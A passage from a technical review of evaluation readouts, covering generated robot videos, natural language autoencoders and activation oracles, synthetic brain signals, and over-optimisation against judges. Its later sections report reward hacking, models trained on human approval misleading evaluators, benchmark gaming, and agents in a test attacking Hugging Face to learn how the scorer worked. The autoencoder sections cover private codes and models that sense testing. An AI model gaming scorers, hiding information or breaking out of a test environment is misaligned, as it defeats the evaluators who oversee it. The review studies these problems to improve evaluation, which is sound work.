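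Videos that look realistic can still contain these errors. Ma and colleagues compared automatic measures of video quality with human ratings of how well videos reproduced real trials. Measures of background and texture stability correlated negatively with the human ratings, at about −0.4. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but is useless for evaluating a policy.

### Sampling settings

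Many video generators start from random noise and remove it in a series of sampling steps. Using fewer steps saves time and money, but Scardecchia and Yang found that the number of steps can change which robot policy ranks first.

One study ran three policies (OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X) on 17 tasks inside several world models, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring the videos. For a conventionally built world model, cutting the number of generation steps from ten to two lowered the correlation between these scores and real success rates from 0.51 to 0.21. It also made Octo score higher than OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on the real robot. The correlation across tasks within each policy barely changed, so the two-step videos still distinguished easy tasks from hard ones about as well as the ten-step ones.

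World models trained to make the next frame easier to predict kept the policies in the right order at two sampling steps, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.67. The experiment covers only three policies and one training run of each world model, and its real success rates come from earlier published trials, but it is still a good reason to treat the number of sampling steps as part of the readout. A team that validates a world model at ten steps and then switches to two to save money has to validate it again.

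### Few policies and unfamiliar policies

Most validation studies use only a few policies. With three, a world model whose scores were random would rank the policies correctly one time in six, and the correlation between its scores and the real results would exceed 0.9 about one time in seven.

More trials of the same policies don't solve this. *Physical Canvas* (2026) tested three policies on four tasks, with three batches of 20 scenes for each combination. Training its world model to track the physical state of the scene raised the average within-task correlation from 0.60 to 0.89. Each correlation still covers only three policies, and the repeated batches make the estimates of their success rates more precise without adding evidence about a fourth. Combining tasks has a similar weakness, because a world model can get a high correlation by separating easy tasks from hard ones, as the two-step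 videos did.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies with 90 sessions each. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to nearly 1. But the world model received each policy's complete sequence of movements, so the policy never responded to the generated video. If a policy reacts to what its cameras show, someone has to run the trial to get that sequence.

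How much the policies differ matters more than how many there are. The Gemini Robotics Team's eight checkpoints were all built from the same base model. Results on them are good evidence that generated video can rank the next checkpoint, but much weaker evidence that it can rank a competitor's policy that moves the arm differently.

Unfamiliar movements can even reverse the direction of the error. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) reports that, in tests with a physics simulator, a world model underrated policies whose movements resembled its training data and overrated those whose movements didn't. The policies still ranked in the right order, but such errors would reverse the order of two policies with close enough success rates. For example, if a familiar policy succeeds 60% of the time and an unfamiliar one 55%, underrating the first by five points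 and overrating the second by five would put the worse policy ahead by five points.

A team that wants to compare policies from different sources should therefore validate on at least one family of policies that contributed nothing to the world model's training data. It should also include policies with similar real success rates, since almost any world model can tell a good policy from a hopeless one. (Policies trained inside the world model are harder still, because training can reward them for exploiting its errors.)

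### Correct rates with the wrong failures

Developers also watch failed episodes to decide what to fix, and a world model can predict the right success rate while showing the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a robot that picks up a cloth and drops it. In the generated video, the robot tries to pick up the basket instead. Both episodes count as failures, so the success rate is unaffected, but a developer watching the video would try to improve the robot's planning when the problem was its grip.

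One study tested how well seven world models predict how often robot policies fail through bad planning and how often through bad execution. On tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, the predicted frequencies were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. All seven models, including the one that best tracked overall success rates, also did poorly at predicting which policies fail at which stage of a task.

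The world models were even worse at predicting the effect of small changes to a scene. The researchers looked for pairs of similar scenes in which a slight change, such as moving an object, made a policy's success rate drop sharply in the simulator. In 95.2% of the tests on RoboTwin, the world models understated the drop. A policy can therefore look robust in generated video even if moving a basket slightly would make it fail. Claims about robustness need real trials, or at least simulator trials, before and after the change.

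### Combining generated and real trials

A team can use generated video alongside real trials. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues use prediction-powered inference to combine many simulated trials with a few real ones, treating the simulated result as the readout. They draw scenes at random from the range they want to report on, build a simulated copy of each and run the policy in every copy. They then run the real robot in a random subset of the scenes, which becomes the labelled sample.

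In their tests of two policies, simulated trials reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. This is useful but modest, since they note that most studies in the field report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials. Their method also applies to generated video, though the savings figure doesn't carry over because they used a physics simulator. The method may even be easier to apply with generated video, because the world model can start from a photograph of the real scene and nobody has to build a simulated copy.

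Such savings depend on the video and the real trial agreeing scene by scene, and a high correlation across policies doesn't guarantee that agreement. A team can measure it only by starting both from the same arrangement of objects.

The real trials also have to use the policy under test, since corrections borrowed from another policy are as risky here as they are with judges. Even then, the simulated trials may add nothing to the real ones if the gap between simulation and reality is too large, as it was in one case Badithela and colleagues report.

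## Outputs checked by reconstruction: descriptions of model internals and synthetic brain signals

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, checks a description of a language model's activation by having a second model rebuild the activation from the text. It counts the description as good if the result is close to the original. It uses this indirect check because researchers can't test such a description directly, the way they can test a generated video of a robot by running the robot.

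A *reconstruction test* checks a generated output by trying to recover its source from it. It is like checking a translation by translating it back. A match means the translation preserved something, but two translators who share a mistake can also produce a match.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built this test into the training of their *natural language autoencoders*. Each autoencoder pairs two models that start as copies of the model under study, and training repeats these steps:

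1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation of its own.
3. The training program measures the squared distance between the two activations. It rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the distance small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller still.

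Unprepared copies write nonsense about activations, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. They score an autoencoder by the share of variation it explains:

share explained = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the activations

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Training on summaries gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and training with the reward raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

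The reward doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are true, and the best evidence that they contain real information comes from other checks. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

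They could also change the model's behaviour by editing a description. Just before the model wrote the second line of a couplet, which it would normally end with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse. They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

To check descriptions of a model's suspicion that it is being tested, the researchers changed conversations in ways that should make that suspicion more or less likely. The descriptions mentioned tests more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. These results support using the descriptions to tell whether suspicion became more or less likely, but they don't establish that any single description is right. The method also flagged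 two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Both were about designing evaluations, so the topic alone may be enough to trigger a flag.

### Why false claims survive reconstruction

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations. The reconstructor turned each description into an activation, and Denamganaï checked which of the 40 real activations was closest. In 95.0% of cases, it was the one the description had been generated from. Another model then rewrote the descriptions to make one claim false, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a question about trademark compliance. With the altered descriptions, the closest activation was still the correct one 94.9% of the time.

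A rough summary is enough to tell one conversation from 39 others, so this test reveals little about individual claims. Denamganaï also ran a harder test, which checked whether the original description led to a reconstruction closer to the real activation than an altered description did. The original did so only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

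An activation can be treated as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the reconstruction error as the angle between the true direction and the reconstructed one. This angle is typically about 22 degrees. Changing one word of the description moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error, so the size of the error hardly changes. Similarly, someone who is 22 kilometres north of a town and walks 1.6 kilometres east ends up √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06, kilometres from the town.

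In the experiment, a false claim raised the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a description of a different conversation raised it by about 24 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true raised it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as a false claim. The reconstruction therefore depends far more on how a description is worded than on whether a particular detail is right.

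This test favors the autoencoder, because a human reader wouldn't have the real activation for comparison. It is also narrow, because every false claim was about the text of the conversation. Results might be better or worse for claims about a model's plans or intentions.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found the same weakness by altering 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from an autoencoder for the same model. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. That figure is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing 2% by 0.28 to adjust for this gives only about 7%, although the two checks aren't identical.

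Training can produce a good reconstruction score even when the verbalizer starts out making implausible claims. Denamganaï recounts an experiment in which Zhang and Turner first taught a verbalizer to make such claims. After full training, its autoencoder explained 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for an ordinary one. A language model judged only 0.7% of the verbalizer's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one.

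A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together can also develop a *private code*, in which false wording carries real information. For example, the verbalizer might write "red" whenever a story contains a key, and the reconstructor might learn to treat "red" as "key". Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial stories whose facts were known exactly. Switching to a separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes. The original reconstructor depended on the coded claims 53% to 89% of the time, and the new one only 8% to 23% of the time, though it still depended on true claims.

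Private codes seem to be a smaller problem in autoencoders for full-sized language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could paraphrase descriptions or translate them into French with a small loss. In Denamganaï's test, a typical rewording by an outside model moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as substituting another conversation's description would. But one rewording in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and reading the text didn't reveal which ones.

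### How many claims are false, and which to trust

Researchers call such invented details *confabulation*. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured it by having a language model split descriptions into single claims and compare each with the text that produced the activation. In four released autoencoders, the text contradicted or didn't support between 76% and 93% of the claims. For example, one text gave a performer's real name, but the description gave three invented names.

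The count may somewhat overstate how often the descriptions are wrong, because an activation can contain a guess about how the text will continue, and an accurate report of that guess would still count as unsupported. The figures also include errors made by the judge, which was itself a language model. Even so, a reader who took the descriptions literally would be wrong about the text most of the time.

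The same descriptions were still informative. Using only the description, a model could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. Lek and colleagues also tested pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Before training with the reconstruction reward, a model gave the right answer roughly two to three times as much probability when it had the matching description as when it had the other one. After training, it gave three to eleven times as much. The descriptions had gained both specific information and false claims.

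In the three autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, confabulation and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims was substantial but roughly constant during training on Claude models. Better reconstruction scores did not mean fewer false claims in either case.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against their source texts and found that the descriptions got broad themes right more often than names, quotations and other details. Most of the false details were related to the text's subject. For instance, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once.

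Deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets is a weaker guide, because deleting true claims did more damage on average but the results for individual claims were noisy. These rules all come from claims about the text, and nobody has confirmed that they hold for claims about a model's intentions.

### Activation oracles and measures of confidence

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher runs the target model on a prompt, saves its activations at the last ten positions, and adds their directions to the oracle's own activations at ten placeholders before the question. The oracle then answers in ordinary text. It needs no reconstructor because it is trained on about a million examples with known answers, but auditors usually want to ask questions whose answers nobody knows.

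Researchers can find out when an oracle is right by planting a fact in the target model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used 20 copies of each target model, each trained to hint at one secret word without ever writing it. The oracle receives no text from the target model, so without the activations it could be right at most one time in 20.

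They compared several ways of attaching a confidence to the answer:

- *Scoring candidates:* a program calculates how probable the oracle finds each of the 20 possible words and picks the highest. The confidence is that word's share of the total.
- *Agreement:* the oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the confidence is the share of the most common answer.
- *Stated confidence:* the oracle writes a number from 0 to 100.

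The last three columns below show how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure would score 50%.

| Oracle | Accuracy in free text | Accuracy with candidates | Candidate score | Agreement | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 94% | 83% | 52% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 94% | 85% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 92% | 72% | 50% |
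| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 96% | 89% | 53% |

Scoring candidate words worked best for every oracle. In free text, the oracles often wrote generic words such as "secret" or "password", and scoring only the 20 candidate words excluded these. Among the most confident half of the resulting answers, at least 90% were correct. The confidence numbers that the oracles stated were useless, and the oracle for Gemma 2 wrote "100" almost every time.

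An auditor may also want the confidence to be *calibrated*, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. At the default randomness setting, the agreement measure was off by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the oracle. Torrielli and colleagues show that five secret words with known answers are enough to choose a better setting.

Scoring candidates works only if the list contains the right answer, because the method always picks something from the list. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list. Agreement between attempts can then help the auditor decide which answers to investigate first, but it detects only errors that vary between attempts. If an oracle makes the same mistake 20 times, its answer will look certain, as a panel's verdict does when the judges share an error.

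Good results on planted facts may also not carry over to what a model learned in ordinary training. Denamganaï cites a finding by Cooney and colleagues that many models trained to lie for such tests don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A tester should therefore confirm the planted state by another method.

Tests also need a comparison with a model that reads only the conversation, because Millicent Li and colleagues found that such a model can solve existing benchmarks for activation describers. Denamganaï suggests altering the internal state of the model being described while leaving the conversation unchanged. A model that reads only the conversation could then only guess, so any better result would have to come from the activations.

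### Training for descriptions that are easier to check

Part of the problem is that the reconstructor must give a single answer. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description narrows this down to east or west. The reconstructor still has to choose one direction. Without the description, guessing east gives squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. With the description, the possible errors are 0 and 4, so the average is still 2 even though the verbalizer has supplied real information.

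Lek and colleagues designed *Flow-NLA* to reward such information. Its reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description now helps by ruling out north.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary training | The same with Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
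| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The new descriptions were about as useful for classifying the text, but predictions of whether Apertus would answer or refuse a request became four points less accurate. Flow-NLA is an improvement, but most claims in its descriptions are still false or unsupported. Its reward is based on the activation rather than on whether each claim is true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour unsupported wording. Denamganaï proposes rewarding the autoencoder directly for telling true descriptions from altered ones, but nobody has tested this yet.

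Dingeto instead changes the model under study. During that model's training, small linear predictors must recover chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts in a readable form. On the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The model became negligibly worse at predicting text.

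The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. A separately trained linear predictor could reliably detect chosen words in its activations, but a new verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. A team that controls a model's training and knows which facts it will need could therefore read those facts with the linear predictor and use descriptions to suggest what else to investigate. This method does not cover facts the team did not choose in advance.

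### Noise ceilings for synthetic brain signals

Neuroscientists also use reconstruction tests, although they can compare a predicted brain response, such as one from TRIBE v2, with a real scan. That comparison is difficult because real scans are noisy. *BrainJanus* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between repeated scans of the same people viewing the same pictures stayed below 0.65.

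This noise limits how well any prediction can match a scan, a limit researchers call the *noise ceiling*. Wu and colleagues use the correlation between repeats as the ceiling, which is too low. Suppose each scan is the person's true response plus independent noise, and two scans have a correlation of 0.64. The true response then accounts for 64% of the variation in each scan, and a perfect prediction of that response would have a correlation of √0.64, or 0.8, with a single scan. Averaging three scans removes some of the noise and raises the ceiling to about 0.92.

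A prediction can come close to the ceiling without containing much information about the picture, because brains respond to all pictures in partly the same way. *SENSA* (Zou, Qing and colleagues, 2026) showed this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Its predictions correlated with the real recordings at 0.677. When the researchers paired every prediction with the wrong picture's recording, the correlation was still 0.637. Using the average response to all training pictures as the prediction for every picture gave 0.660.

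They then subtracted that average from both the predictions and the recordings. The remaining correlation was 0.200 with the right pictures and almost zero with the wrong ones. This is much lower than 0.677, but it measures what a researcher would want from a synthetic response to a particular picture.

### Decoding pictures from synthetic scans

To get around the noise, some researchers judge a synthetic scan by decoding a picture from it and comparing that picture with the one the scan is supposed to represent. Wu and colleagues show that a method can easily pass this test without predicting anything about a brain. In their method, an image model turns the picture into a list of numbers. The list is copied into the synthetic scan, the remaining positions are filled with zeros, and the decoder then extracts the list.

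This trick scored 100% on all four percentage-based measures. Pictures decoded from real scans scored about 94% to 95% on two of those measures, though with a different decoder. A higher score than real scans get should make a researcher suspicious, because an accurate synthetic scan shouldn't contain more information about the picture than a brain recording does.

Wu and colleagues respond by training their own model without directly matching its output to image features. Its synthetic scans scored 73% and 75% on the same two measures, ahead of simpler methods at 66% to 72%. Training this way removes the incentive to hide the picture in the scan, but the comparison still relies on decoded pictures. A decoder trained only on real scans, and fixed before the generator's training begins, would guard against this particular problem because it could not have learned where the list was hidden.

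A stronger check is to use the synthetic signals to decode real recordings. Zou and colleagues adapted their generator to each new person using that person's EEG recordings for 400 pictures, then generated the person's expected responses to 200 other pictures. Comparing these with the person's real EEG identified the right picture 25% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. A simpler model fitted only to that person's recordings reached 3%. Adding synthetic recordings to the real ones for the 400 pictures also raised a separate decoder's accuracy on real EEG from 5.3% to 10.5%.

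Researchers who generate pictures to produce a chosen brain response need a further check, because their search may exploit errors in the model that predicts the response. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) optimised pictures with one such model and evaluated them with a second, which was built on different image features and not used in the search. In their examples, the second model's predictions also rose overall as the search progressed. This makes it less likely that the gains came from errors specific to the first model, although errors in the underlying scans could affect both. The researchers therefore also scanned new participants as they viewed pictures designed to change activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The measured responses were consistent with the predictions.

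## What happens when a readout becomes a target

A search for pictures can exploit errors in the model that predicts brain responses, and judges, simulated users and world models have the same weakness. A labelled sample measures how a readout errs on ordinary outputs, but using the readout to choose or improve outputs leads to unusual ones. A very high readout may then mean that the output is good or that the readout is wrong.

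A readout can become a target in three ways. A team may generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest readout, or it may train a system to score well. Developers or the evaluated system may also deliberately game the evaluation.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose an assistant drafts 100 answers to a question and a judge picks the one it scores highest, a method called *best-of-n* selection. The answers' true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same mean and spread. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 3.55.

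Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how much of such a score is real:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The fraction is one half here, so the winner is worth only about 1.77, and the other half of its score is luck. Selection still helped, since a random answer would be worth 0, but a perfect judge would have picked one worth 2.51.

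A random labelled sample can't reveal this problem, because the judge's error averages zero over all 100 answers. The judge would look unbiased on the sample, and PPI would leave the winner's score at 3.55.

If the judge's errors follow a bell curve, choosing from more candidates always gives a better winner. This is no longer true if the judge also makes rare, very large errors. In the last column below, the judge overrates one answer in 1,000 by a huge amount that varies from answer to answer.

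| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality with rare gross errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The judge has a 63% chance of grossly overrating at least one of 1,000 candidates, in which case the most overrated answer wins regardless of its quality. With 10,000 candidates, this is almost certain, and the winner is no better than a random answer.

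*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of items scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models that score answers and found scores consistent with light tails. This is only mildly reassuring because, as they acknowledge, real errors are probably not independent of quality.

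Selection can also favor wrong answers when scores have no heavy tail. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose there are equally many correct and wrong answers, and both sets of scores are normally distributed. Correct answers average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Although correct answers score higher on average, wrong answers outnumber them by about 17 to one above 4 points, so a team that picks the highest-scoring answer from enough candidates will usually pick a wrong one.

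A judge can agree closely with experts overall and still select poorly, because selection depends on how well it separates answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The judge's scores could still correlate highly with the experts' scores across the whole dataset, because they reflect which questions are easy.

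The same effect appears in robots that consider several movements and carry out the one with the best predicted result. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the more movements a robot considered, the more likely it was to choose one whose predicted result was too optimistic.

### Training against a readout

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. If the judge scoring the outputs consistently overrates some feature, the system can learn to include it every time.

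Gao and colleagues gave the standard account of what follows. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large *reward model*, a model that predicts which answers people prefer, as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. The gains followed two formulas:

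- best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones. The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly errors reduce them. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Independent bell-curve errors can't explain why the true score falls, since they would only slow its rise. The smaller models must therefore have made other kinds of error.

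More labels postpone the peak, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger standard, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the true gain can't exceed roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality, K the amount of optimisation (the KL divergence), M the number of labelled comparisons and p the share of them relevant to a given question. If every comparison were relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 would raise this ceiling by only about 40%. In their experiments, the best true gain followed the square root of log M closely. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fit almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but the diminishing returns are clear.

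Current language-model judges produce the same rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers from a separate benchmark, and these grades were not used in training. The Claude score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the GPT-4o-mini score on the same answers rose to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the Claude score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

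A stronger judge reduces reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then used three leading models to check each criterion that a judge had newly marked as satisfied. For medical criteria, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as marking a two-part requirement as satisfied when only one part was met, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

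Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can't make up for a bad rubric. After a model was given medical training with the stronger judge, the three leading models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer can go wrong, and about 90% of the rubric's weight was for things to include, with only about 9% for errors and things to avoid.

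Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to find out when training exploits them. The judge gave a bonus for one feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise of the answer itself. Six of eight runs exploited the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began earlier when the feature tended to appear in answers that were already good, because training reinforced both together. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced the rewarded feature in the other two runs, so training had little chance to reinforce it.

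The problem also occurs with human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models on human approval made evaluators accept more wrong answers. The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 on programming problems, although the models hadn't become better at the tasks. If half of the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise would lift the approval rate by 12 points with no improvement in the answers. The evaluators had only a few minutes per item, so experts with more time might have done better. But a team can't assume that human judgments remain an accurate reference after a model has been optimised for human approval.

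### Gaming by developers and by the evaluated system

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested how far a judge-based benchmark could be gamed. They submitted a "model" that gave every question the same uninformative answer, written to confuse the judge. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compared answers. The benchmark's earlier correction for length bias didn't prevent this, because the answer exploited a different weakness.

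Later judges fixed some of these weaknesses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that judges often accepted nearly empty answers to reasoning questions. They trained a new judge on examples of such answers marked as wrong, and it almost never accepted them. The improvement covers only the kind of answer in the training examples.

Developers can also bias a leaderboard by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each receive a score with a random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Chatbot Arena uses human votes, so a better judge wouldn't solve this. A leaderboard can prevent it by publishing every result or by rescoring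 the chosen variant with new votes.

An automatic optimiser can game a judge without anyone intending it to. Wahi describes a program that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its score for explaining contract problems. The judge favoured explanations containing certain stock terms, so the program made the agent put them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems. In other tests, agents copied the expected answers from saved results they had found. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% for the same agent in a sealed environment.

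More capable agents have gone much further to learn how an evaluation works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. METR had about 1,300 records, including the agents' reasoning, but the records were very long and it relied heavily on AI to read them.

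Keeping the scoring method secret is therefore weak protection if the evaluated system can search for it. The evaluator also has to isolate the test so that the system can't access the scorer or old results.

### A hidden second measurement

Most of what is known about over-optimisation comes from experiments with a second measurement that wasn't used in training. Such a measurement is also the most useful warning a team can have. If the training score rises while the second score falls, a constant bias in either one can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that changes as the answers change could explain it, so the team should also read some of the answers.

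Using a different generator for the second measurement helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Wang and colleagues trained a model on instruction-following tasks using a judge they had deliberately biased to reward self-praise. The model scored 23.7% on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3% for a model trained without that bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model trained with the biased judge scored 10.5 and the other scored 8.5. A team using Arena-Hard as its independent check would have preferred the model that was worse at following instructions.

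The two measurements should therefore use different methods as well as different generators. Mahmoud and colleagues found the rubric's faults by having the same three models grade without it. Adding a fourth model with the same rubric probably wouldn't have revealed them. A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together also need an independent check, since their private codes were detected only by using a separately trained reconstructor.

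A hidden measurement also becomes less reliable with use. If a team compares 50 versions on it and keeps the best, the measurement has become a selection target too, and the winning score will be somewhat too high. The team needs to base the final figure on data it hasn't used to make any choice.

### Fresh labels for the winners

Evaluators can find out directly how good the selected outputs are by collecting reference measurements after the selection. In the example with 100 candidates, an independent measurement of the winner would average 1.77 instead of 3.55, because the luck that helped the answer win doesn't affect the new measurement.

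The labels have to come from the selected answers. Suppose a company picks the best of 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions. Experts should grade a random sample of the 1,000 selected answers, not of all 100,000 candidates. PPI then works as usual. Landesberg and Narayan likewise require new labels from each system before reusing a calibration.

A team can also use labels to decide how many candidates to generate. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a labelled set to estimate how true quality changes with a candidate's rank by score. If quality stops rising near the top of the ranking, the team should generate fewer candidates. This check requires labels for enough top-ranked candidates, but a random sample of 100 would include only about one from the top 1%.

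*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* presents a method for estimating the risk of generating too many candidates from the scores alone. This costs less than using labels, but it assumes that correct and wrong answers form separate groups of scores. If the judge scores wrong answers higher on average, the estimate may be misleading, so the method can't replace labels when the judge's accuracy is in doubt.

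### Limits on optimisation

A team can also stop optimizing before errors dominate the score. Reinforcement learning usually limits optimization with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better true score at any given distance from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail altogether if errors are heavy-tailed, because a system can then reach an enormous score while staying close to the original model and becoming no better.

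Yang and colleagues tried making the target less predictable. At each training step, their program ignored a random part of the rubric, so no single criterion counted every time. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model under the hidden judge, with about half of the criteria dropped:

| Training | Best hidden score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
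| Medicine, random criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, random criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

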